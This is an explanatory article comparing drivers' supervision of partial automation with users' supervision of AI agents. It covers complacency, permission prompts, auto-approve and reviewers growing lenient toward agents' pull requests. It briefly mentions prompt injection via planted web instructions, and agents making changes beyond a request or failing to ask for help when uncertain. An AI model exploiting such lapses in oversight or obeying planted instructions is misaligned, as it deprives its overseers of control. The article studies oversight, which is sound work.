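# What Long-Term Driver Experience with Partial Automation Suggests about Trust in AI Agents

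## What do drivers and users of AI agents supervise, and how?

Partial automation is driver assistance that both steers a car and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to act at any moment. An AI agent is a language-model system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a command line, a browser or office software. The two technologies work very differently, but they leave people with a similar job: a machine does most of the work, and a person, the supervisor, has to notice and correct its mistakes. Drivers have done this job on public roads for about a decade, and researchers have filmed and questioned some of them over weeks and months. Users of agents have done it for a much shorter time. Whether drivers' experience can help predict what will happen with agents depends first on what each kind of supervisor does.

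### A motorway trip under partial automation

The usual classification of driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Partial automation is Level 2. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and from Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task while it is on. The level applies to the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can run at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in a side street.

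A commuter might join a motorway in a Volvo S90 and switch on Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, describes this system. The car holds the speed she chooses until a slower vehicle appears ahead, then drops back to a set following distance, while keeping itself in the middle of the lane. SAE Update (2022), the standards body's periodical, gives free-flowing traffic on interstate-type roads in fair weather as the typical conditions for such systems. For twenty minutes she doesn't need to intervene. Then the lane markings run out at some roadworks and the car begins to drift, possibly without an alarm, and she steers it back.

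Those twenty minutes count as driving. According to a chart of the levels in SAE Update, people are driving whenever these features are on, even if their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering, and they must supervise constantly. *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, adds that the driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". Some newer Level 2 systems let drivers take their hands off the wheel, but drivers must still monitor.

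SAE International assigns roles by how a system is designed, not by how people use it. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control "still has the role of driver". The same reasoning applies to the commuter with Pilot Assist. However, this is an engineering definition, and local law determines who pays after a crash.

### Three tasks for an AI agent

*Trustworthy agents*, a post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use as it works on a task. An agent plans, acts, checks the result, adjusts and repeats these steps until it finishes or needs something from the user, whereas a chatbot only answers.

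A developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. The agent opens several files, edits a function, runs the test, reads the new error message, edits again and stops when the test passes. Each step is an action on the developer's machine, and some actions, such as deleting a file, may be hard to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) put the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at about 45 seconds, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops. In early January 2026, however, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

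Suppose someone asks a browsing agent to book a restaurant table for four on Friday. The agent searches, compares free slots, fills in the booking form and submits it. It may choose the wrong Friday, or it may read a web page containing instructions planted to hijack it. This kind of attack, known as prompt injection, has no everyday counterpart in driving.

The office task, filing receipts from a business trip, is Anthropic's example. The agent transcribes each photographed receipt, picks out the amount and vendor, chooses an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again.

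Users of AI agents don't have to watch the screen the whole time an agent is working. In some of Anthropic's products, users decide in advance whether the agent may always take each kind of action, must ask first, or may not take it at all. A user might let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval for every invitation it sends. Users therefore do part of their supervising through settings that they can change at any time, an option that drivers of partially automated cars don't have.

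### Watching, approving and reviewing

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening, and notes that monitoring can be continuous, scheduled or triggered by an event. For drivers and users of agents, oversight consists of three practices.

One way to supervise is to watch continuously and step in when something looks wrong. The commuter supervises only in this way. A developer can also do it, by reading the agent's output as it appears and interrupting when the agent takes a wrong approach.

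Another way to supervise an agent is to approve single steps. The agent stops before an action and shows a permission prompt, a request for the user to approve that action. Claude Code long asked by default before it ran commands or modified files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Since August 2026, an automatic check has replaced the user's approval by default in new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans. Users can also approve several actions at once. In what Anthropic calls Plan Mode, the user reads, edits and approves the agent's whole plan before the agent carries it out, and can still interrupt afterwards.

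The remaining practice is to review finished work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions that Nuro, one of its customers, runs research agents overnight that have pull requests (packages of proposed code changes) ready for people to review by morning. Nobody watches the steps or approves them one by one, but a person can still reject the result before it is used.

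Driving allows mainly the first of these. Some cars ask the driver to confirm a lane change, but no one could approve each small steering correction at motorway speed. A driver can also review camera footage after a journey, but that is too late to prevent a crash. Users of agents can combine all three within one task. However, an agent may hand parts of its work to other agents running in parallel, and Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may be infeasible in systems made up of many agents.

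A driver who watches the road less is supervising less, because the driver has no other way to supervise. But a developer who stops approving individual commands may have stopped supervising or may have started reading the finished code more carefully, and a log of approvals does not show which.

### Trust, reliance, calibration and complacency

Research on how people use automation is much older than either technology and supplies most of the vocabulary. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work from psychology to organisational theory, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. An "agent" here can be a person or any automated system, including an autopilot. Trusting a system therefore means believing it will do what one needs when one could be harmed if it does not. The commuter trusts Pilot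 Assist if she expects it to hold the lane through the next bend, and the traveller trusts the office agent if he expects it to enter the right amounts on a claim that carries his name.

Reliance is what a person does with the system, such as taking both hands off the wheel or sending an expense claim without reading it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes an intention, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances permit. People may trust a system but leave it off because switching it on is too much trouble. They may also rely on a system they partly distrust because they are overloaded or have little confidence in their own ability to do the task by hand.

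Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's reliability in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's abilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They use specificity to describe how closely trust follows the abilities of particular functions and changes in circumstances, rather than settling on one general impression. A well-calibrated driver expects the car to cope with a dry, well-marked motorway and takes over before roadworks. A well-calibrated developer lets the agent rename a variable unsupervised but reads every line when it alters a payment system.

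Parasuraman and Riley (1997) define misuse as overreliance on automation, which they say can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. They define disuse as neglecting automation that would have helped, and attribute it mostly to false alarms. Complacency is a form of misuse in which people check a system less than its failure rate and the consequences of failure warrant.

A rough calculation shows how that definition applies. Suppose the system fails with probability *p*, a check catches a failure with probability *q*, an uncaught failure wastes time *L*, and the check takes time *c*. Checking saves time on average when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *c*. To use invented numbers, say one in 200 of a coding agent's commands is bad, and ten seconds of careful reading would catch nine in ten of the bad ones. If a bad command destroys a day's work (480 minutes), each check saves a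 little over two minutes on average, which is well worth ten seconds. If a bad command only leaves a file untidy and takes a minute to repair, each check saves about a quarter of a second. A developer who approves commands without reading them is therefore complacent if the commands could be destructive, but not if they could only make a minor mess. For the commuter, looking at the road is nearly always worthwhile, because a glance takes almost no effort and a missed failure could kill someone.

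A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and takes this as a sign that many click reflexively, though it grants that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. Whether 97% is too high depends on how many of the prompts users should have refused, which the approval rate doesn't show.

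### Why a questionnaire and a camera can disagree

Researchers usually ask people about trust because it is an attitude, but they can film or log reliance. People's answers may not match the recordings, even when everyone is honest.

In *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, an online survey by Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), drivers appeared slightly less careful when asked about specific activities than when asked about their behaviour in general. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.41 to the statement that they trusted their car to keep its speed and distance, and 4.34 to the statement that they monitored its performance most of the time. Engaging in other activities scored 2.27. Yet a larger share of respondents reported texting, eating or looking at the landscape with the automation on than in manual driving. Respondents had first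 read a description of partial automation which said that their eyes remain on the road, and this may have nudged a few answers towards the approved behaviour. Many of them also came from owners' clubs and forums, whose members are likely to be enthusiasts.

People also often fail to notice or remember their own lapses. A driver who looks at her phone for four seconds may not remember it that evening, but a camera will have recorded it. The camera records only what her hands and eyes do, so researchers have to guess why she moved them. IIHS introduces its field study by saying that drivers take their hands off the wheel more often "as they develop trust in automated systems", but its results cover only hands, phones and attention to the road, and bored drivers would look much the same on video. Anthropic similarly infers growing trust from the increasing use of auto-approve (a setting that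 lets the agent act without asking each time), but adds that some users may simply be configuring the product to their taste.

People who score high on a questionnaire measuring complacency may not be worse at monitoring automation. Lee and See cite a 1993 laboratory experiment in which high scorers caught 53.4% of the automation's failures and low scorers caught 18.7%, when the automation's reliability stayed constant. They call the result unexpected and tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. One experiment is weak evidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that people who say they trust a system check it carelessly.

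### What it means for a finding to carry over

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that drivers showed more signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist than at the start. The claim that this "carries over" to AI agents could mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence.

The most modest claim is that users of agents, like drivers, check less as they get used to the system. Testing this requires measuring how much users check early on and again later, preferably in the same people, because those still using a tool after six months may have been more trusting from the start. The measure also has to cover approving, watching and reviewing together, or else a switch from one to another will look like a decline in checking.

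It is harder to show that checking declines for the same reason in both groups. Drivers may look away because long stretches without a failure give them nothing to respond to, while a developer may approve commands faster because she has learned which ones are harmless. Checking could therefore fall in both cases for unrelated reasons. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary one supposed cause, such as how often the system fails, while holding the rest steady, and test both drivers and users of agents. The distinction matters because a remedy has to address the cause. A reminder to pay attention may help a driver whose attention has wandered, but it won't help a user who is already looking at the code and cannot see what is wrong with it.

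The claim that the effect has the same size is the boldest and the least likely to hold. IIHS first announced that drivers in the Pilot Assist study were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month. It then found errors in its video coding, recoded the footage and raised the figure to more than three times. The correction changed the size of the effect but not its direction, and the study had only ten drivers. The best-known figures for taking hands off the wheel, 12 times before the correction and 17 times after it, have different baselines. The first compares the drivers with manual driving, and the second with their own first days in the car.

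Supervision of a car is hard to compare with supervision of a coding agent because seconds with eyes off the road and the share of prompts approved have no common unit. Any ratio also depends on how attentive people were at the start, and the two settings differ in how often systems fail, how much harm a failure does and how long the supervisor has to react. The closest thing to a shared measure is the catch rate, the share of failures that the supervisor notices and stops. Catch rates would still be hard to compare unless the failures were about equally frequent and equally easy to see.

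## What happens to drivers' attention over weeks and months?

Few researchers have filmed the same drivers when partial automation was new to them and again once they were used to it. The most detailed record comes from 29 people in the Boston area who took turns borrowing two Volvo S90s for four weeks each.

### Four weeks with Pilot Assist

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported that disengagement rose over the month among the first ten volunteers in the trial, which IIHS and MIT ran. IIHS had to recode the footage of these volunteers. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged when they handled electronics or took both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, which manages speed and distance but not steering, disengagement stayed at or below the level of manual driving.

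In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) returned to a revised version of those drivers' data and added 19 more people. Everyone had about 90 minutes of training, including a supervised motorway drive, and then used the Volvo in place of their own car, switching the automation on or off as they liked. Coders marked every moment of "visual-manual activity" in the video: handling a phone, pressing buttons or using the car's screen, eating, drinking, grooming, reading, or reaching for something. The analysis covers 138.8 hours of driving on motorway-type roads at speeds above 25 mph, all with video clear enough to code.

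Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial without the researchers asking them to, so Reagan and colleagues split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between them and group C after both. The table gives the share of time each group spent on visual-manual activity and the hours of Pilot Assist driving on which that share is based.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist |
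|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.6, then 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 2.4, then 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 18.0, then 7.9 |

In the first fortnight, Groups A and B were cautious and less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when they drove by hand, which makes sense for people watching an unfamiliar machine steer. By the second fortnight, their distraction with Pilot Assist had more than tripled and exceeded their manual rate. Group C either skipped the cautious stage or got through it too quickly for the fortnightly figures to show. From the start, its drivers were busy with something else for about a third of their Pilot Assist time, roughly twice their manual rate, and that share stayed about the same.

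The groups also spent the time on different activities. Group A's time spent manipulating a phone with Pilot Assist on rose from 1.3% to 6.3%, and their time with both hands off the wheel from 0.5% to 6.2%. Group B almost never let go of the wheel and used electronics less than before, but the share of time they spent eating, grooming and doing similar things rose from 1.1% to 24.0%. If only phone use had been measured, group B would have seemed to become more careful. Group C mostly used phones and the car's own controls.

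Over the whole month, only group C was clearly more distracted with Pilot Assist than without it (about 32% of the time against 17%, weighting each fortnight's share by its hours). Group A was distracted for about 11% of its Pilot Assist time and 14% of its manual time, and group B for about 11% and 12%. IIHS's press release for the trial, *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), states that all three groups did distracting things more often with Pilot Assist, which is true of the second fortnight but not of the whole month.

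### How far to trust the Volvo figures

The main reason for caution is the small amount of footage, shown in the hours column. In the second fortnight, group A's ten drivers produced about one hour of usable Pilot Assist footage between them, and group B's produced about 36 minutes. Group B's 24.7% therefore comes to roughly nine minutes of video, nearly all of it eating, drinking or grooming, so a single long meal could shift the figure.

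Reagan and colleagues express the change as an odds ratio. The odds of distraction are the time spent distracted divided by the time not distracted, so group A's odds with Pilot Assist went from 5.7/94.3 to 18.8/81.2, a ratio of about 3.8. The study's statistical model, which accounts for repeated observations of the same driver, gives 3.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.96 to 11.2. That interval includes 1, which would mean no change, so group A's increase is not quite statistically significant. Group B's ratio is 4.37 (1.20 to 15.8), so the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise in the odds to a nearly sixteenfold one. Group C's ratio is 0.91 (0.69 to 1.21), which is no detectable change.

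Group A also became more distracted when driving manually. The increase was smaller than with Pilot Assist, but it was statistically significant (1.39, interval 1.04 to 1.85) because there was far more manual driving to measure. The same happened in group C. Some of what looks like growing ease with the automation may therefore be drivers getting used to the borrowed Volvo. In group B, however, distraction fell slightly during manual driving and rose sharply with Pilot Assist.

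The difference between the fortnights may also reflect a change in who was using Pilot Assist. Every driver made trips in both fortnights, but nobody had to keep using the system. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried it warily, decided against it and stopped. If so, these wary drivers are largely missing from the second fortnight's Pilot Assist data, and average distraction would rise even if no individual had changed.

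The trials also cannot be counted as three repetitions of one experiment. Group A consists of the same ten people as the 2021 study, so it is not a fresh test of that study's result. Group C differed from the others in several ways. Its members had newer software with more insistent hands-on-wheel warnings, and the researchers recruited them by weekly motorway mileage instead of a five-day commute. In training, groups A and B heard overviews that stressed the system's limits, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Any of these differences could explain why group C was so distracted from the first fortnight. A general taste for multitasking explains it less well, because group C began only slightly more distracted than the others in manual driving. Reagan told IIHS that the team could not say for sure whether the software caused the differences.

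Hours of use may matter more than weeks. Group C used Pilot Assist for 18 hours in its first fortnight, about two hours per driver. Over the whole month, drivers in groups A and B averaged little more than a quarter of an hour each on the roads analysed. If people relax after an hour or two of uneventful assistance, group C would have done so within days, and the fortnightly averages would not show it. The trial can't confirm this, but phrases such as "after a month of use" may mislead when the use was so light.

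### Six to eight weeks of commuting in Utah

Researchers at the University of Utah ran a longer trial in which drivers used the automation far more. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American road-safety charity, summarises it in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023). Thirty drivers with no experience of vehicle automation each learned to use one of five cars with Level 2 systems. They completed a test drive, took the car home and were filmed commuting in it for six to eight weeks, then repeated the test. They used the automation more than 70% of the time, and this share hardly changed over the period. They used it less when driving conditions were demanding.

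In the test drives, the researchers measured mental workload with a detection response task, in which drivers respond to a simple signal that recurs at irregular intervals. Slow or missed responses mean that driving is taking more mental effort. Workload was higher with the automation on than off. The Utah team takes this to mean that drivers may pay more attention to the road under partial automation, at least while they are learning to supervise it. After the weeks of commuting, workload with the automation had fallen significantly, but only on the easier of the two stretches of motorway.

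It is uncertain how much of the extra effort came at the beginning. Reagan and colleagues cite two journal papers by Amy McDonnell, one of the Utah researchers, and her co-workers, and describe the results differently. They say new users had about the same workload with and without the automation on the first drive, and a higher workload with it only after six weeks. In both accounts, workload with the automation fell on the simple road. Workload is also an indirect measure of attention, because a driver who is worrying about what the car will do next has a high workload whether or not she is looking in the right place.

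The commuting footage partly supports the Volvo findings. As the weeks passed, the cars issued more warnings and the drivers did more secondary tasks. But secondary tasks increased by a similar amount whether or not the automation was on, so the Utah team doubts that overreliance was the cause. The team suggests instead that drivers grew more comfortable doing other things in those particular cars. Distraction during manual driving also rose in Volvo groups A and C, which fits that explanation. Group B's figures don't fit it, but they come from very little footage.

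On this point, the Utah result is stronger evidence than the Volvo result. The two studies had similar numbers of participants, but those in Utah used the automation for most of their commuting over a longer period, and the study included control conditions to account for differences in roads, weather and traffic. Distraction rose week by week, and without manual driving as a comparison, the researchers could easily have attributed the increase to the automation.

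The increase in warnings is harder to dismiss because it suggests that drivers supervised the system less closely while it was running. But warnings are an imperfect sign of inattention. In a separate IIHS and MIT trial with Tesla's Autopilot, about half of the warnings came when drivers had at least one hand on the wheel, and drivers learned the timing of the reminders well enough to stop them from escalating.

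### Owners and borrowers

A month or two may be too short for habits to settle. In *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tried to address this with two existing sets of recordings. One set showed people who owned cars with speed and steering assistance, whom the institute had recorded for a year. The other showed 120 people who had borrowed such cars for four weeks. The analysis used data from 30 of the owners, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which sponsored it.

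Owners' odds of doing a secondary task that needed their eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high with both kinds of assistance on as when both were available but off. They also looked away more often and for longer. During secondary tasks with the assistance on, they looked away from the road ahead almost 30% of the time. Borrowers, by contrast, were more likely to do secondary tasks when driving without any assistance.

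Dunn and colleagues propose that drivers pass through three phases. In the novelty phase, they test the system and may not trust it. In the second, they adapt to it and can begin to rely on it too much. In the third, as experienced users, they may become inattentive or drowsy because they have too little to do. The Volvo groups that started out cautious and then relaxed would fit the first two phases. The drowsiness results fit less well, because on this account drowsiness should have been more common among the owners than the borrowers. Signs of drowsiness appeared in four of the owners' sampled trips (0.6%), but in 5.4% of the borrowers' samples with both systems on.

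Owners and borrowers differ in more than experience. Someone who pays for driver assistance may have wanted it so they could do other things at the wheel, and might have behaved the same way on the first day. Following the same drivers over time would avoid this problem. The Virginia Tech team had a year of footage of the owners, but their fourteen research questions compare driving with and without assistance, and none is about how the owners changed during the year.

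The two sets of recordings also differ in ways unrelated to the drivers. For the owners, the researchers matched each sample of assisted driving to an unassisted one by the same driver at a similar speed, time of day and day of the week. For the borrowers, they took a sample from every stretch of assisted driving above 40 mph with visible lane markings, without matching, so a borrower's unassisted driving could include different roads and traffic. Some of the owners' cars also steered back only when they reached a lane marking, which falls short of Level 2. Dunn and colleagues analysed the two sets separately for these reasons, so the contrast between owners and borrowers suggests an effect of experience but does not measure one.

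More recently, the institute's *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) combined four sets of recordings, including drivers with and without Level 2 experience. Drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for more of the time, when a Level 2 system was on than when it was available but off. But inexperienced drivers spent longer than experienced ones on tasks involving the central controls and instrument panel. As drivers become familiar with a car, they learn where the buttons are, which shortens some distractions even if they become more willing to start them.

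Some recordings show experienced users staying attentive. Dunn and colleagues mention early results from MIT's filming of Tesla Autopilot drivers, who acted in advance or responded at once when the car met a difficult situation. The MIT researchers concluded that these drivers had remained "functionally vigilant". Drivers who look away more often don't necessarily do so at the wrong moment, but these preliminary results from a subset of the data can't establish how often they do.

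### What drivers describe after months or years

Interviews cover much longer periods. For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in 2022. The drivers had used Autopilot, which Tesla designed for motorways, for an average of 27 months. Most also had FSD Beta, which they had used for an average of eight months. This unfinished system extended the automation to city streets but still required constant supervision.

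Forty-six drivers described becoming complacent with Autopilot. One had gone 44 miles on a motorway without looking up. Another, with almost three years' experience, would look away for a couple of minutes on a straight road if he could see far enough ahead. A third worked on a laptop along a country road until the car entered a small town well over the speed limit and the police stopped him. Fifteen said their minds wandered or they nodded off. But 47 said Autopilot made them more aware of their surroundings, because they no longer had to concentrate on staying in lane and could watch the traffic. A driver could well experience both complacency and greater awareness, on different roads or different days.

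The same drivers talked about FSD Beta differently. Nordhoff and colleagues recorded no complacency with it, and 25 drivers said it increased their workload. One had taken over 43 times on an 11-mile round trip. Another put his attention at 200% of normal with FSD Beta and 80% with Autopilot. Drivers watched the system that kept making mistakes and relaxed with the one that seldom did. This suggests that a lack of visible failures plays a large part in reducing attention, and that time alone doesn't reduce it.

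That comparison benefits from covering the same people, but the two systems differ in more than reliability. City streets require more attention than motorways, the drivers had used FSD Beta for less than a third as long, and Tesla had warned them by email that it might "do the wrong thing at the worst time". One driver quoted in the paper admitted to nodding off while using FSD on empty highways, so the contrast does not always hold.

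Two years later the software had improved, and some of the same relaxation appeared with FSD. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) reports interviews with 17 users between March and July 2024, after the system had left its beta phase. They had six months to five years of experience, and 15 reported using FSD for at least 90% of their driving. Many had grown comfortable gradually through repeated use. One said that during long use "you could zone out" and not remember driving. Another had fallen asleep on the highway for what he said was a few seconds.

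Their attention also rose at times. The driver who spoke of zoning out became more alert after the car made an unexpected manoeuvre. Another, who had watched the car handle the same intersections correctly "98 times" out of a hundred and then do something different, said he never fully trusted it. He sometimes turned the system off to keep his own skills sharp. One driver had to rebuild trust after each software update. Mukherjee and colleagues describe cycles of comfort and renewed caution. A comparison of two fortnights, or of two test drives six weeks apart, would miss them.

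Interviews are poor evidence of how common these behaviors are. Nordhoff and colleagues recruited through owners' forums and social media, 91% of their respondents were men, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly for their high safety scores. Mukherjee and colleagues found participants on social media and through personal referrals. The counts show how many people mentioned a behavior, and others may have done it without saying so. Drivers describing how they have changed also rely on memories that may be years old. Some had habits that predated the automation. One man who answered emails with Autopilot on said he used to read a newspaper on his phone while driving a Honda Civic.

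### Attention is not the same as trust

Most of these studies measure attention or something close to it, such as where people look, what they do with their hands, and how quickly they respond to a signal. Reagan and colleagues attribute the rise in the second fortnight to drivers having developed trust, and Dunn and colleagues suggest that borrowers avoided distraction because they lacked it. Both are reasonable guesses, but the footage would look the same if drivers had only become better at judging when it was safe to look away from the road.

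As drivers in the Utah study gained experience, they reported less stress, more enjoyment, greater willingness to hand over control and more comfort in not monitoring the car closely. The researchers also asked about trust, and were surprised to find that it did not appear to influence how people rated the automation, how attentive they were while using it or whether they intended to use it. Drivers can evidently relax their supervision without any clear link to what they say about trust.

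Other studies have found conflicting results even on whether experience raises trust. Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023), in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?*, cite one study in which trust fell after people drove a partially automated car on real roads. They cite another in which trust and perceived safety rose after people experienced automated driving, while the same people spent more time on other tasks and less on watching the road. Nordhoff and colleagues' own survey measured trust directly in 628 responses, but only once, so it cannot show how any driver's trust changed.

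It is equally hard to say how many of these drivers were complacent, because eating a sandwich on an empty motorway is less risky than eating one in heavy traffic. Reagan and colleagues accept that, other things being equal, a distracted driver should be safer with lane-centring than without, although nobody has yet demonstrated this. But the assistance may also tempt people into distractions they would otherwise have avoided. Whether the habits in the footage cause more crashes depends on which effect is larger, and a study of 29 drivers over four weeks is far too small to show which.

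Few video studies follow drivers for longer than two months, and much of the footage is of early systems that required hands on the wheel. Newer cars that allow hands-free driving and track the driver's eyes may produce different habits. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a larger project, now under way, to analyse recordings of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. The researchers will also examine whether drivers switch the system on because they already intend to do something else, which could bias any comparison of driving with the automation on and off. The published plan does not include tracking how drivers change from month to month, although recordings of that length would make it possible.

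## Do users of AI agents check less as they gain experience?

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer of its actions individually but interrupt it more often. Both findings come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which drew on millions of interactions with the company's products. Whether these users check less overall depends on why they interrupt and how carefully they read the finished work.

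### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic examined how behaviour varied with the number of sessions a user had completed, using accounts opened after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and this share rose gradually to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more frequent. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

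Anthropic thinks users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. Anthropic argues that people can oversee an agent well without approving every step, as long as they can intervene when it matters. The closest parallel in driving is the group of Tesla owners whom MIT researchers called "functionally vigilant".

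The default settings complicate this reading, because a new user who had never opened the settings counted as careful. Some users who still received prompts had also exempted many actions from approval. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Most of these rules covered everything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. The auto-approve figures therefore probably understate how many actions went ahead without a person looking at them. An automatic check is now the default on several plans, so later figures for those plans will not show how many users chose to stop approving actions themselves.

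### Who reaches 750 sessions?

The accounts in the February study were at most five months old when Anthropic published it. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

Auto-approve use can rise with experience even if nobody changes their habits, because people who don't use it may be more likely to quit. Suppose 100 people try the agent, and 20 use auto-approve from the first day while the other 80 never do. If all 20 become heavy users but only 30 of the 80 do, auto-approve use would rise from 20% among beginners to 40% among veterans, close to Anthropic's figures. The Volvo trials had a similar problem, because wary drivers may have stopped using Pilot Assist before the second fortnight. Anthropic can link a user's sessions over time, so it could check for this by following only the accounts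 that eventually reached 750 sessions, but the published chart does not show that comparison.

Lasting differences between people seem large. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how much independence they gave the agent in each of 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. The rest has no single explanation and includes measurement error. Each developer answered only once, so we can't tell from the survey whether the more trusting developers started out that way. But with differences this wide, selection could produce a good part of Anthropic's curve.

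### Why do users interrupt?

People interrupt an agent for many reasons besides catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 7% of cases users had enough help to carry on alone, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they changed their requirements. Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include stopping a dangerous action, though some such cases may be counted as "corrections" or fall into smaller categories that Anthropic left out.

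Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked developers why they step in. 65% chose the agent misunderstanding the task or heading in the wrong direction, 54% a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% changes beyond what they had requested. Only 34% chose a risky or destructive command. These answers suggest that most interruptions steer the work, which is a useful part of supervision. They don't prove that developers overlook dangerous commands, which may be rarer than misunderstandings, but a developer who is quick to redirect a clumsy solution may still miss a command that deletes the wrong folder.

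Anthropic reports interruptions per turn, and a turn can contain any number of actions. If experienced users let the agent take twice as many actions per turn, a rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Among its own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. Interventions most likely fell because Claude needed less help. The interruption rate therefore depends on the task and the agent as well as the user's attention.

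Users who stop approving actions still get questions from the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. But these questions help only if the agent recognises its uncertainty, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

### Do reviewers of finished code stay careful?

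If developers have moved their attention from single steps to results, they should at least review results as carefully as before. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub, a site for sharing code, over seven months of 2025. Their study is closer to the Volvo design than Anthropic's chart is, because it compares each person's early and later behaviour.

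Yu and colleagues split each reviewer's record at the midpoint and found that approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Just over half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code, from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

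The team also collected reviews of human-written code from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than human pull requests (30.7% against 37.8%). By June they approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often, and approval of human work had fallen, so a general rise in leniency does not explain the change. In the Utah driving study, by contrast, much of the apparent effect of automation disappeared in the comparison with manual driving.

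Reviewers may have approved more because the agents' code improved. The four agents that Yu and colleagues compared all received updates during 2025, and the team had no direct measure of whether their code got better. The team nevertheless favours habituation over well-founded trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, because better code would give even a reviewer who read every line more reason to approve and fewer faults to comment on. The team also found that a reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, but each reviewer's experience grows as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

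We also don't know how long anyone spent reading. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but Yu and colleagues think most of this was waiting, as reviewers built up a backlog. The study shows that the same people let more of the agents' code through with fewer remarks, but not whether they let more bad code through.

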